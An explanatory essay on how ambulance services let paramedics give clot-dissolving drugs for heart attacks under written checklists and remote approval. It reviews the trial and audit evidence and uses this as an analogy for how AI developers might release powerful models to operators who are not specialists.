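# Releasing AI tools to non-specialist operators under written protocols and remote supervision: the example of prehospital thrombolysis

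## What is prehospital thrombolysis, and who decides what?

Prehospital thrombolysis is the treatment of a heart attack with a clot-dissolving drug before the patient reaches hospital. An ambulance crew gives the injection, often in the patient's home and usually with no doctor present. The crew follows a written protocol, and in some services must first phone someone more senior. The drug can save the patient's life, but it causes a stroke in about one patient in a hundred. Ambulance services have therefore had to decide under what conditions people who are not heart specialists may use it. Companies that train powerful AI models face a similar decision about who may use those models and under what supervision.

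### The disease and the drug

The heart attack in question is the ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), in which a clot blocks one of the arteries that feed the heart muscle. The blockage typically shows on the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, as a rise in a stretch called the ST segment. About a quarter of all heart attacks are STEMIs, according to Ambulance Victoria's *Annual Report 2024/25 Victorian Ambulance STEMI Quality Initiative (VASQI)* (2026), which covers heart attack care in one Australian state.

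The muscle beyond the blockage begins to suffer permanent damage within minutes. Doctors have two ways to reopen the artery. In angioplasty, a cardiologist threads a thin tube through the blood vessels to the blockage and opens it from inside, which requires a specially equipped hospital. In thrombolysis, also called fibrinolysis, a drug breaks down the clot. Australian and New Zealand crews use tenecteplase, which is given as a single injection. It attaches to fibrin, the protein mesh that holds a clot together. According to Queensland Ambulance Service's *Tenecteplase*, the drug then converts plasminogen in the clot into plasmin, which breaks down the mesh.

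Angioplasty is the better treatment for patients who can get it quickly. *Prehospital Fibrinolysis Therapy in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a literature review by Alsomali, Alateeq and colleagues (2024), puts angioplasty's success rate at over 90%, compared with 50–60% for the drug. But the review also reports that each half-hour of delay is associated with roughly 10% higher mortality, and that patients get the drug 30 to 60 minutes sooner when it is injected in the ambulance rather than in hospital. The guidelines it covers recommend the drug when angioplasty is more than two hours away.

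The danger is bleeding, because a drug that dissolves the clot in the heart can also dissolve a clot that is sealing a damaged vessel elsewhere, most dangerously in the brain. *Thrombolysis use in STEMI patients in Central Asia* (Aslonova, Amanov et al., 2026) puts the risk of bleeding inside the skull at 0.5–1% and of major bleeding at 4–6%. Patients with a STEMI accept that risk in exchange for a better chance of survival. Patients with the other main type of heart attack, in which the ECG lacks the STEMI pattern, run the same risk without any benefit. Choosing the right patient is therefore critical, and the crew has to do it fast, with an ECG machine and whatever the patient can tell them.

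### One call

For example, a 60-year-old man might have chest pain in a Queensland town two hours by road from the nearest hospital that does angioplasty. The paramedic who reaches him is an "advanced care" paramedic, the lower of the two grades that may give the clot-dissolving drug. Queensland Ambulance Service's *Pre-hospital cardiac reperfusion* (2024) sets out what she does next.

She records a 12-lead ECG. The trace qualifies if the ST segment is raised by at least 1 mm in two neighbouring limb leads, or 2 mm in two neighbouring chest leads, and if the main spike of the heartbeat has a normal width or shows one permitted variant. The computer in her monitor also analyses the trace. If it does not identify a heart attack, she must email the ECG to the service and phone its advice line. She also asks for a critical care paramedic, the higher grade, but must not delay treatment to wait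 for one.

Then she answers every question on a checklist. Has the pain lasted more than twelve hours? Can he reach an angioplasty hospital within 60 minutes? Has he ever bled into the brain, or had a stroke in the past three months? Is he on blood thinners? Is he 75 or older? A past brain haemorrhage rules the drug out. In that case, because they are so far from an angioplasty hospital, she would take him to the closest suitable hospital for a delayed angioplasty and phone the advice line, which notifies the state's retrieval service. She also phones the advice line if she is unsure of any answer. Under Queensland Ambulance Service's earlier protocol for paramedics acting alone, *Autonomous fibrinolysis administration* (2021), a single "unsure" ruled the drug out.

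The man passes the checklist. She reads him a set statement, which gives the risk of stroke as about 1% and of major bleeding as about 4%, and he consents. Before she can inject, she must email a photograph of the ECG with his name, date of birth and weight, ring the advice line, and report that she has completed the checklist and found no contraindication. The clinician on the line reviews the ECG and dictates the doses, which she writes down. A critical care paramedic with the same patient would skip this call and take the doses from the form.

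She gives the tenecteplase, along with two drugs that hinder new clots, and takes him to hospital under continuous monitoring. In remote areas the advice line also alerts the state's retrieval service. Afterwards she must file the case data, including an image of the first ECG, and the service audits every such case.

All this takes about half an hour. In New Zealand, the median time from the ambulance's arrival to the injection was 33 minutes in 2023–24, according to the country's ambulance records (Callejas, Fowden and colleagues, 2025, *National STEMI report*).

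### Who decides

Two people besides the paramedic had a say in that injection, and one of them has probably never heard of the patient.

That person is the medical director, the doctor responsible for an ambulance service's protocols and for reviewing its care. In *Medical oversight of EMS systems*, a textbook chapter on American practice, Bass, Lawner and colleagues (2015) list the powers a director needs: to approve protocols and equipment, set further training, run quality reviews, and grant, suspend or revoke a crew member's permission to practise. Directors make nearly all of these decisions before or after a call. According to the chapter, many directors have much less authority than this in practice, and some have only the title of "medical advisor".

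The director's decisions reach the crew through the written protocol, a set of standing instructions on when the crew may act without asking and when it may not. *Organizing Quality Control in EMS* (1988), an article in JEMS, a trade magazine for ambulance staff, uses the term slightly differently. It reserves "protocol" for a description of how the service should respond to a given problem, which may or may not include "standing orders".

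Remote direction is live instruction or approval from a supervisor who is not on the scene. The supervisor decides only whether the current patient should get the drug now. This supervisor is seldom the medical director, who usually delegates the job to doctors in hospital emergency departments. The supervisor does not have to be a doctor, and in Victoria may be a senior paramedic. Much ambulance work therefore involves little personal contact between crews and the doctor responsible for them. EMRA's *Medical Direction in EMS*, an article from an American association of emergency medicine trainees, cites a national survey in which more than a third of ambulance staff had had no contact with their medical director for six months.

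The crew decides whether the pain is typical, whether the ECG meets the criteria for treatment, and whether to believe a patient who denies having had a stroke. The supervisor on the phone mostly has to rely on these judgments.

Services differ in who makes the final decision. Ambulance Victoria lets its intensive care paramedics give the drug without consulting anyone, while its other paramedics must first speak to a senior colleague or an on-call cardiologist. In New Zealand, according to Callejas and colleagues, paramedics act alone if every answer on the checklist is "no", and seek clinical advice if any answer is "yes" or "uncertain". *Keys to Achieving Target First Medical Contact to Balloon Times* reports that treatment is chosen after a discussion with a cardiologist in the Hunter New England district of New South Wales, which covers 130,000 square kilometres and has only one angioplasty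 centre.

Aslonova and colleagues give an example of what can happen without these safeguards, even among hospital doctors, who have far more general training than an ambulance crew. Karakul, a district in the Bukhara region of Uzbekistan, reported a treatment rate of 110%, meaning that more patients received thrombolysis than were diagnosed with STEMI. Poor record-keeping may explain part of the figure, but Aslonova and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors misread ECGs and treated people who did not have a STEMI. The region had no mandatory criteria for the diagnosis and no audit that would have caught the mistakes. One statistic from one district is weak evidence, but it suggests that doctors, too, need a protocol and a review of their decisions.

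### From asking permission to standing instructions

The original plan for better ambulances, proposed by the US National Academy of Sciences in 1966, was to put doctors in them. Several European countries do send doctors to patients, but American cities mostly trained "physician surrogates", who soon became known as paramedics. A remote link to doctors helped them win permission to work. In Miami, the fire department's medical director, Eugene Nagel, persuaded the authorities to let firefighters use defibrillators and set up drips. HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher for the ambulance trade, credits this to his introduction of telemetry, which sent patient data to a distant doctor.

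Los Angeles County began training its first paramedics in 1969, and the following year California became the first state to authorise them by law, according to Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Historical Timeline*. Under one early paramedic act, which EMS1 quotes, paramedics could inject drugs only under a nurse's direct supervision or on the orders of a doctor or nurse. Smith (2012) recalls in *40 Years and Counting* that crews in Illinois in the mid-1970s examined the patient, phoned the hospital, passed on the history and received their "orders". Written procedures hardly existed. A paramedic who worked in Oregon and Washington told Rubin (2016), in *Medical Control*, that "it was a mother-may-I system then", in which he had to call for permission to give even aspirin.

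The calls took time and often changed nothing. *On-line Medical Direction* (Wuerz, Swope and colleagues, 1995) reports on 245 cases followed by observers at one university hospital. Doctors on the line gave orders in only 47, and many of those orders covered steps that standing orders already allowed. A US federal agency warned in 1996 that long conversations with hospital doctors were delaying patients' arrival at hospital. In 1997 Los Angeles County approved protocols that let the city's fire crews give life-saving treatment without contacting a hospital. Bass and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the vast majority of American ambulance transports involved no live consultation.

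Decisions about thrombolysis have also moved from doctors to ambulance crews, but more slowly. New Zealand crews used to send the ECG to a hospital and wait for a doctor to authorise the drug, but now decide most straightforward cases themselves. Queensland and Victoria still require the lower grade of paramedic to call a doctor for authorisation.

Mohamud Daya, medical director of an Oregon fire service, is uneasy about relying so heavily on written protocols. He told Rubin that nobody can write one for every condition, and gave the example of a sedative that lowers blood pressure. The protocol permits it at a reading of 100 or above, but a sensible paramedic will start with a fraction of the dose if the patient's reading is 101.

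### What "non-specialist" means

A "non-specialist" here is a trained health worker, not a layperson, who has learned one narrow part of a specialist's job. A paramedic, for example, lacks a cardiologist's training but has learned to recognise a particular pattern, rule out particular dangers and give a particular drug.

The extra training can be short. *Prehospital thrombolytic treatment of acute ischemic stroke* describes training for a related treatment, thrombolysis for stroke with a remotely controlled scanner. A two-day course for 50 paramedics and 30 nurses was followed by a compulsory certificate in scoring stroke severity and at least two rounds of simulation. The simulations included conditions that mimic a stroke but no complications of the treatment, which seems a notable gap.

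Short courses improve paramedics' ECG reading only to a limited extent. *A novel training program for enhancing paramedics' electrocardiogram interpretation skills* reports on 58 Japanese paramedics who took six half-hour lectures and worked through eight cases. Their median score on a 20-question ECG test rose from 12.5 to 15, still a quarter of the answers wrong. Ambulance crews in general may miss up to one STEMI in five at first assessment, according to *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes*. The computer reading and the phone call are there partly to compensate for these errors.

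Crews who seldom give the drug may also struggle to stay competent, as NASMeD warns in *The use of pre-hospital thrombolysis for ST elevation myocardial infarction* (2021), its position statement for British ambulance services. The statement makes regular assessment and audit conditions of using the drug.

### Where crews still use it

Angioplasty has restricted the drug's use mainly to remote areas. In Britain, NASMeD supports prehospital thrombolysis only where patients would get angioplasty far more than 150 minutes after the emergency call, and its examples are remote parts of Scotland and a few places off or on the English south coast, such as Scilly and the Isle of Wight. In California, paramedics were not permitted to give the treatment in 2015, according to *Chest Pain of Suspected Cardiac Origin*.

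Prehospital thrombolysis remains routine where distances are long. Victorian crews gave the drug to 205 of the 2,874 STEMI patients they attended in 2024–25. In New Zealand, 22% of STEMI patients received it in 2023–24, up from 13% two years earlier, while 66% went straight to an angioplasty hospital. Time thresholds differ between services. Victoria and Queensland consider the drug when angioplasty is more than 60 minutes away, and New Zealand does so when the journey would take more than 90 minutes. The 2025 Australian guideline allows 120 minutes from first medical contact, according to WA Country Health Service's *Specialised Medication Tenecteplase for Cardiac Thrombolysis Guideline*. In poorer regions with few angioplasty centres, the drug is still the main treatment available but is often underused. In Bukhara, 86 of 278 STEMI patients received it.

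### Two ways to carry the model over to AI

The AI model can be compared to the drug, the developer (the company that trains the model and sets the terms of its use) to the medical director, and the operator (the organisation or person that uses the model) to the crew. For example, technicians at a small water company might use a powerful AI model to look for security holes in their own control systems. They know their plant well but are not security experts, and the same model could find holes in other people's systems. The developer might write a protocol setting out what the technicians may do without asking, require live approval for riskier steps, and review the records afterwards.

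Prehospital thrombolysis is an imperfect analogy for releasing an AI tool. The manufacturer of tenecteplase does not supervise ambulance crews, whereas an AI developer would act as both manufacturer and medical director, with a commercial interest in wide use. The heart attack patient who bears the risk also stands to benefit and can refuse treatment, but the technicians' AI tool may harm strangers who were never asked.

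Alternatively, the AI can take the crew's place. It gathers the facts, works through the protocol and proposes an action, which a human professional elsewhere approves or refuses. The Queensland monitor already does a small part of this, since its reading of the ECG helps determine what the paramedic must do next. Alsomali and colleagues would like AI tools that speed up both diagnosis and the choice of treatment.

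In both arrangements, the supervisor cannot see everything. The main question, though, concerns the arrangement in which the AI corresponds to the drug. Can developers give a powerful and possibly harmful tool to people with narrow training, and keep it safe with a written protocol and a remote supervisor?

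## How does a checklist turn a judgement of risk and benefit into a rule?

Before a paramedic uses a checklist, somebody has already weighed the drug's benefits against its harms for patients in general and turned the answer into a list of questions. The paramedic works through those questions instead of weighing benefit and harm for the particular patient. The standard method comes from two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published it in 1975.

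### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient may or may not have a disease, the doctor has one treatment to offer, and the decision cannot wait. Call the probability of disease p. If the patient has the disease, treatment leaves him better off by an amount B, the benefit after subtracting side effects. If he does not have it, he gets only the side effects, and treatment leaves him worse off by H. The doctor should treat when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

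p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (B + H) > H, and so

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, which depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If harm and benefit are equal, the doctor should treat when disease is more likely than not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a 10% chance of disease is enough.

If a drug saves 30 lives per 1,000 patients who have the disease and kills 10 per 1,000 who do not, the threshold for giving it is a 25% probability of disease (10/40). If 1,000 people receive the drug and 250 of them have the disease, it saves 7.5 of the 250 and kills 7.5 of the other 750, so the total number of deaths is the same as without treatment. If 400 have the disease, the drug saves 12 and kills 6.

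Often the doctor can also run a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. The thresholds depend partly on how reliable and how risky the test is. Phoning a senior colleague is also a kind of test, and its main drawback is delay.

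The formula suits a protocol because nobody has to calculate at the bedside. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* explains that the original idea was to set the threshold before seeing any patients, using population figures for risks and benefits.

### Real figures for the drug

JRCALC, the committee that produces the national guidelines for British ambulance crews, approved a script for obtaining a patient's consent. According to its *Consent for Thrombolysis* (2002), a paramedic whose patient asks for details should say that treatment saves about 4 lives in every 100 and causes a stroke in about 1 patient in 200. Queensland's more recent statement puts the stroke risk at about 1 in 100.

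We can put these on one scale by counting a stroke as equal to a death, which is crude but cautious. On the British figures, the drug saves 40 lives per 1,000 and causes 5 strokes, so B is 35, H is 5 and the threshold is 12.5%. With Queensland's stroke risk, B falls to 30 and H rises to 10, which gives the 25% threshold in the example above. Under the formula, many patients who probably are not having a heart attack would be treated in either case.

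The 40 lives saved per 1,000 are an average that includes patients in whom the drug fails to open the artery. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) accounts for this risk of failure separately and derives the threshold as a function of the chance that treatment works. For example, if the drug worked half as often but caused just as many strokes, it would save 20 lives per 1,000, and the threshold would double from 25% to 50%.

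These sums compare treatment with no treatment, but crews rarely face that choice. A patient who does not get the drug at home will usually get it in hospital about an hour later, after a doctor has examined him. B is then only the benefit of getting the drug an hour earlier, and estimates of that benefit differ by a factor of more than ten.

*Prehospital thrombolysis*, a reference page for doctors from Primary Care Notebook, gives two estimates of the benefit of earlier treatment. In the GREAT trial, each hour's delay led to 21 more deaths per 1,000 patients within 30 days, among those who could have had the drug two hours after their symptoms began. Across six randomised trials, crews gave the drug 58 minutes earlier than hospitals did, and 16 fewer patients per 1,000 died. Pooled data on patients treated in hospital give a much lower figure of 1.6 lives per 1,000 for each hour. One of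 the letters discussing that figure in *New performance indicator should take account of prehospital thrombolysis* (2022) concedes that the benefit of prehospital treatment "could be much greater", but puts the maximum at 30 per 1,000.

| Source of the estimate | Lives saved per 1,000 by treating about an hour sooner | Threshold if H = 5 | Threshold if H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREAT trial | 21 | 19% | 32% |
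| Six randomised trials | 16 | 24% | 38% |
| Pooled hospital data | 1.6 | 76% | 86% |

If we go by the hospital figure, a crew should be nearly certain before injecting. The randomised trials deserve more weight because they directly compared ambulance treatment with hospital treatment. Alsomali and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of six randomised trials, in which prehospital treatment cut the odds of death by 17%.

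If angioplasty is close by, B is negative, because the drug would delay or replace a better treatment. When angioplasty is far away, B is uncertain, and NASMeD admits that evidence is lacking on which treatment is better for patients who would wait more than 150 minutes from the emergency call. Some British crews still carry the drug for these patients, so the protocol rests partly on judgement even though thrombolysis is one of the most thoroughly studied treatments in medicine.

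### From the formula to yes-or-no questions

The JRCALC checklist of the mid-2000s had two parts, and the paramedic had to answer yes to every question. The first part was mostly about whether the patient was having a heart attack. The paramedic had to confirm that the patient had had typical pain for at least 15 minutes, that the ECG showed the raised ST segments, and that the pain had built up over seconds or minutes. Pain that starts totally abruptly may mean a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and a clot-dissolving drug can then kill. The paramedic also had to confirm that breathing did not affect the pain, since pain that changes with each breath suggests inflammation around the lungs or heart. A yes to each of these questions raises p.

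The second part, on bleeding, excluded patients with a recent stroke, stomach ulcer, operation or head injury, and anyone taking the blood thinner warfarin. A tendency to bleed raises H and lowers B, because it endangers the patient whether or not he is having a heart attack. On the figures above, a patient with a 4% risk of a stroke from the drug can expect as much harm as benefit from it even if the diagnosis is certain. His threshold is 100%, so no ECG result can justify treating him.

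Other questions set limits on age, blood pressure and the time since the pain began. There is a time limit because a patient treated later has less heart muscle left to save.

The checklist roughly approximates the formula by turning each sliding scale into a cut-off and treating each answer separately. A 76-year-old with a textbook ECG and half an hour of pain fails on age. A man of 74 passes with a systolic blood pressure of 158, just under the limit of 160, and an ulcer that healed seven months ago, one month outside the exclusion period. Under the formula, the older patient might well be the better candidate. But a paramedic can apply the list in a few minutes under stress, and an auditor can check afterwards whether she did. Such a list is workable for heart attacks because an ECG can show one at the bedside, whereas in a stroke only a brain scan reliably distinguishes a clot from a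 bleed.

Hospital doctors have more room for judgement. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals' *Thrombolysis checklist STEMI* (2021) allows treatment up to twelve hours after symptoms begin. It also separates absolute contraindications, which rule the drug out, from relative ones, which the doctor must weigh.

### What strictness costs

In *What percentages of patients are suitable for prehospital thrombolysis?*, Castle, Owen and colleagues (2006) applied the JRCALC criteria for ambulance use to the notes of every patient who had received thrombolysis in one British emergency department in a year. Only 14.2% would have qualified for the drug in an ambulance. The most common obstacle was blood pressure that was too high or too low (50%), followed by pain that had started more than six hours earlier (41.7%) and age over 75 (37%). Nearly two-thirds of patients (63.9%) had at least two contraindications,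 so relaxing any single limit would still have left most patients ineligible.

Hospital doctors thought the drug worth giving to six patients in seven whom a paramedic would have had to leave untreated until they reached hospital. Of every 1,000 such patients, 858 would have waited. If an hour's wait causes 16 deaths per 1,000 patients, about 14 of the 858 would have died because of the delay. On the lower hospital estimate, one or two would have. Both numbers are probably too high, since many of the excluded patients had already been in pain for more than six hours and another hour would have done them less harm.

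Castle and colleagues conclude that the guidelines are an effective tool for identifying patients with potential contraindications. Their data only partly support this. The study included only patients whom a hospital had decided to treat, so it shows how often the checklist would withhold the drug from such patients but provides little evidence about the harm the checklist prevents. The patients it protects best, such as the man with a torn aorta, would not have been in the sample, because a competent hospital would not have given them the drug either.

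*Paramedic-led prehospital thrombolysis is safe and effective* (Khan, Murray and colleagues) reports on 1,062 patients in eastern England who received the drug from ambulance crews. Reviewers judged the treatment inappropriate in 12 cases (about 1%), and none of those 12 patients died. With a threshold of 25% or even 40%, one would expect many more mistakes. The result suggests that crews treated only the clearest cases and that a looser checklist might have saved more lives. It does not prove this, because the threshold applies to the most doubtful patient a crew treats, and an average over all 1,062 reveals little about that patient.

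### How evidence changes the list

The limits on the checklist partly reflect what researchers had studied. NICE, the body that appraises treatments for England's health service, reviewed 14 randomised trials that compared clot-dissolving drugs with one another in more than 142,000 patients. It considered the trials excellent overall, but most admitted only people under 70 or 75 who arrived within six hours of their first symptoms, and all included too few women. An upper age limit of 75 therefore roughly marks the age above which there was little trial evidence, and the drug may still help older patients.

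JRCALC treated some of its limits as provisional. One question required the paramedic to confirm that symptoms had begun less than three hours earlier. JRCALC's *Primary Assessment Question*, a note to crews who had found this question confusing, says that the committee might reconsider the time limit, and perhaps the age limit, as more audit data came in. Castle and colleagues used a six-hour limit, and Queensland now allows twelve hours.

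The STREAM trial, which Armstrong, Gershlick and colleagues published in 2013, changed the dose for older patients. It enrolled nearly 1,900 people who sought care within three hours of their first symptoms but could not get angioplasty within an hour. Half received tenecteplase straight away, and the others went for angioplasty. About a fifth of the way through, the investigators noticed too many brain haemorrhages among patients aged 75 and over given the drug, and they halved the dose for that age group. Over the whole trial, 1.0% of patients in the drug group bled into the brain, compared with 0.2% in the angioplasty group. After the change, the rates were 0.5% and 0.3%.

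European guidelines later recommended the half dose for patients aged 75 and over. Protocols that had excluded these patients could now allow treatment, at a lower H. The evidence for the change is weaker than it looks, because few patients had haemorrhages and nobody randomised older patients between the full dose and the half dose. In the later STREAM-2 trial, everyone in the drug group was at least 60 and was meant to get half the usual dose. Six of the roughly 400 patients in that group bled into the brain, compared with none in the angioplasty group. In three of the six cases, staff had departed from the protocol by giving too much of another blood-thinning drug or by treating a patient with uncontrolled blood pressure.

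### The same inequality for an AI model

In the example of the water company's technicians looking for security holes, p is the developer's probability that the request comes from a company testing its own plant. B is the good the model does in that case, and H is the damage it does if the person asking is an attacker. The developer should allow the use if p exceeds H/(H + B). If one attack does as much damage as 99 honest tests do good, the developer needs to be 99% sure. If the ratio is 999 to one, it needs to be 99.9% sure.

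A written protocol could affect these quantities much as the JRCALC list does. Asking for proof that the company owns the plant raises p. Restricting the model to a test copy of the system, or stopping it from producing working attack code, lowers H. As in the comparison with angioplasty, B is only what the technicians gain over the next safest option, which might be a weaker model or a hired security expert.

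It is hard to estimate B and H for a general-purpose AI model. Researchers measured them for tenecteplase by giving a set dose to thousands of people with one disease and counting the deaths and strokes, most of which show up within a month. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, each with its own B and H, and for most of them nobody has measured either. Damage from an attack may come to light months later in another country, and investigators may never trace it back to the model. Small errors in H would not matter much, but with B fixed at 30, an H of 1 gives a threshold of 3%, while an H of 100 gives 77%. A developer that does not know which H is closer to the truth cannot tell whether to allow nearly everyone or only those it has checked thoroughly.

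The figures also go out of date, because AI developers replace their models every few months. Queensland Ambulance Service uses a checklist dated July 2024, and the tenecteplase in its ambulances is still the same molecule. A new version of an AI model may be better at finding security holes, which raises B for defenders and H for attackers by amounts that nobody knows in advance. The STREAM trial took several years to show that the right dose for patients of 60 may be wrong for patients of 80. If a trial of an AI model took that long, the developer would have withdrawn the model before the results came out.

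Developers can reduce this problem by narrowing the use. They could fix one model version, one kind of security scan and one type of plant, much as a trial tests one drug at one dose, then have a few dozen companies try it and count the holes found and the systems broken. This would give them a usable estimate of B and of the harm from honest mistakes, but they would learn little about deliberate misuse. Patients have no reason to fake a heart attack to get tenecteplase, and could hardly fake the ECG. An attacker who knows the developer's questions can prepare the answers, so passing the checklist is weaker evidence of an honest purpose than a raised ST segment is of a heart attack.

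Pauker and Kassirer's formula also weighs benefits against harms to the same patient. Under JRCALC's script, the paramedic asks the patient whether he would like the injection or more details first, so a man who fears a disabling stroke more than death can refuse. An AI tool can harm people who had no chance to refuse the risk, such as residents whose water supply an attacker shuts down with its help.

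The formula still works if the developer adds up everyone's gains and losses, but an operator's gain then fully offsets an equal loss to a stranger. Many people would want harm to count for more when it falls on someone who never agreed to the risk. If the developer gave such harm three times the weight, the threshold in the first example would rise from 25% to 50%, but no trial could settle whether three is the right weight.

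## Does a remote doctor's approval make the treatment safer?

Some services want a doctor or senior paramedic to approve each injection even after the patient has passed the checklist. Two people should make fewer mistakes than one, but the call takes time, the connection sometimes fails, and the doctor can also be wrong. For clot-dissolving drugs, the evidence mostly favours letting well-trained crews decide alone, although the one direct comparison was not randomised. Requiring approval looks much better when the crew would otherwise not be allowed to treat.

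### Who reads the ECG better?

In *Safety and feasibility of prehospital thrombolysis carried out by paramedics*, Keeling, Hughes and colleagues (2003) tested both arrangements in South Devon, England, without giving anyone the drug. For a year, ambulance crews sent the ECGs of emergency chest pain patients to the local hospital, where the emergency doctor on duty read them. The paramedics recorded their own diagnosis and whether they would have treated the patient. The study used a consultant's reading of the same ECGs as the correct answer.

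The paramedics found 84 of the 118 STEMIs (71%), while the doctors found 90%. However, the paramedics correctly ruled out a STEMI in 97% of patients without one, compared with 94% for the doctors. Over the 660 patients both groups diagnosed, that means about 16 false alarms for the paramedics and 33 for the doctors.

These doctors' main strength was finding heart attacks, and an approval call makes poor use of it. The crew calls only when it proposes treatment, so the doctor can stop a false alarm but never hears about a heart attack the crew has missed. If the two made their mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms from 3% to about 0.2% of patients without a STEMI, but also the share of STEMIs treated from 71% to 64%. In practice, both would probably misread some of the same traces, so both effects would be smaller. A doctor who reads every trace, as in South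 Devon, can catch STEMIs the crew misses, but has to read about seven traces for each STEMI.

The 71% may partly reflect uneven training, since a quarter of the 64 paramedics had not taken the formal course and had learned from colleagues who had. In a later simulation, *New Zealand Paramedics are Ready for An Autonomous Pre-Hospital Thrombolysis Protocol*, paramedics chose to treat in 92% of the cases that called for the drug and withheld it in 95.6% of the others, though simulated patients are probably easier than real ones. Misread ECGs were the most common error in the simulation, and university-educated paramedics did significantly better than those trained in-house.

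In South Devon, the crews reached their decision a median of 28 minutes after the emergency call. Treating patients with a STEMI at that point would have saved a median of 48 minutes. The doctor-assisted version was unreliable because equipment failed and mobile phones had no signal in some areas. Keeling and colleagues had not expected these failures and did not routinely record them, so they could not report how often the failures happened. They concluded that treatment by crews alone seemed feasible and safe. The conclusion about feasibility is reasonable, but the study cannot show that giving the drug is safe because nobody in it received the drug.

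### New Zealand drops the phone call

Under New Zealand's old system, a doctor had to authorise each injection. An audit covering six years of this system in Northland and Hawke's Bay, two regions without an angioplasty hospital, found transmission problems about a third of the time. For 28 of 124 patients (22%), transmission failed completely and the crew could not give the drug.

In May 2015 the ambulance service, St John, began a two-year trial in which crews in these regions decided alone. Researchers compared the 78 patients treated in the trial with the 96 treated earlier on a doctor's authority. The median time from the start of pain to the injection was 87 minutes when a doctor authorized treatment and 65 minutes when crews decided alone. The share of patients who got the drug within 30 minutes of the crew reaching them rose from 28% to 93%.

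Dropping the doctor's approval did not lead to more mistakes. Six of the 96 earlier patients (6.2%) had no rise in the blood markers of heart damage, compared with three of the 78 later ones (3.8%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Still, a doctor had approved all six of the earlier injections, and one of those six patients was the only one in either group to suffer complications from an unnecessary injection. Deaths within 30 days were significantly lower in the later group, but by six months there was no significant difference.

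Davis reports in *New Zealand Paramedic-Based Systems of Care for ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction Patients* that crews also saved time when they referred patients for angioplasty without a doctor's approval.

The 22-minute gain is only a rough measure of how much delay the approval call caused. The two groups come from different years, and patients in the later one called an ambulance sooner (a median of 26 minutes after the pain began, compared with 34), which may account for some of the gain. But the earlier group includes only patients who got the drug from the crew. It leaves out those who missed it because the transmission failed, which makes the old system look better than it was.

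The crews were also unusually well prepared, since all 91 paramedics had already taken part in the doctor-approved programme. St John tightened the protocol when it stopped requiring a doctor's approval. The new version excluded patients aged 85 and over, those with a pulse of 130 or more, and those with one ECG pattern that is hard to interpret. It also required the monitor's computer to identify a STEMI. The paramedic read the trace before looking at the computer's reading, and did not give the drug if the two disagreed.

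St John had in effect replaced a remote doctor with a machine in the ambulance that needs no phone signal. The trial is therefore good evidence for replacing a slow, unreliable check with a fast one, but much weaker evidence for having no second check.

The stricter protocol may have excluded some patients for whom a doctor on the phone would have made an exception. Crews using it assessed 116 patients and withheld the drug from 38. Of these, 28 had a STEMI but also had a contraindication, which in half the cases was very high blood pressure.

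A remote doctor can make a protocol stricter but can also allow exceptions to it, so a service that adds a doctor to make treatment safer may end up treating riskier patients. In a small programme in British Columbia, paramedics phoned a cardiologist before giving the drug. One of the first 13 patients was over 75 and already taking blood thinners. The cardiologist knew this but approved the injection, and the patient later bled into the brain. A review concluded that a hospital would probably have made the same decision.

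### What does the doctor add?

Live advice might be worth some delay if it often changed what crews did. *On-line Medical Direction* found that doctors gave orders in only 19% of cases, while the contacts took an average of about four minutes of radio time, roughly a third of the time in which crews could have been treating the patient. The study still concludes that live direction seems to play an important role in good care. That conclusion is generous, because the benefit depends on how often the doctor changed the treatment for the better, and that share must be below 19%.

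*On-Line Medical Control Versus Protocol-Based Prehospital Care* (Rottman, Schriger and colleagues, 1997) made a more useful comparison in a single American city. In the first phase, specially certified nurses directed the paramedics over a live link, and in the second, the paramedics followed written protocols. The patients had chest pain, shortness of breath or an altered level of consciousness, and the reviewers who scored the records did not know which phase each came from. Inappropriate treatment decisions fell from 7.4% under live direction to 5.1% under the protocols, and crews spent a minute less on scene. Paramedics and hospital doctors fully agreed on the diagnosis in 77–78% of cases in both phases, so talking to a nurse apparently did not help the crews diagnose patients.

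The difference of 2.3 percentage points is small and may reflect experience the crews gained between the phases. But these figures show little sign that live direction was safer.

Estimates of the delay from contacting a doctor vary. *On-line medical command in theory and practice* (Erder, Davidson and Cheney, 1989) studied a system that often required paramedics to make contact, and found that they spent an average of eight more minutes on scene when they did. Sicker patients probably need more advice and take longer to treat, so the call may not have caused all of the extra time.

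American services later stopped asking for approval in most cases, and the remaining calls serve a different purpose. Rai, Tennyson and Marshall, in *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls*, listened to all 519 calls that one group of specialist doctors received in 2016. Crews had consulted a doctor in fewer than 1% of their responses, and the average call lasted three minutes. The most common reason, in about a third of calls, was a patient who refused to go to hospital. Others concerned transfers between hospitals or patients on ventilators. These cases need a judgement that no protocol can settle in advance, and a doctor can make it over the phone. The doctors spoke directly to 48 of the patients who had refused, but changed the minds of only five.

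Remote doctors say no quite often when crews send them every doubtful case. The medical news site the limbic describes a system in which paramedics sent ECGs from patients with chest pain to a cardiologist, who decided whether to have the angioplasty team ready. The cardiologist called for the team in 52% of more than 1,000 consultations, and 97% of those decisions met the ECG criteria. The paramedics were asking a question and had not decided to treat, so the other 48% should not be counted as errors that a doctor caught.

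### Remote doctors with a better view

A phone call and a single ECG give a doctor little information. Remote doctors in Aachen, a German city of about 250,000 people, get far more. They talk to the crew through a headset, watch the patient's vital signs live, receive ECGs and photographs, and can turn on a camera inside the ambulance. German paramedics may give few drugs on their own authority, so the usual alternative to a remote doctor is a second vehicle carrying a doctor.

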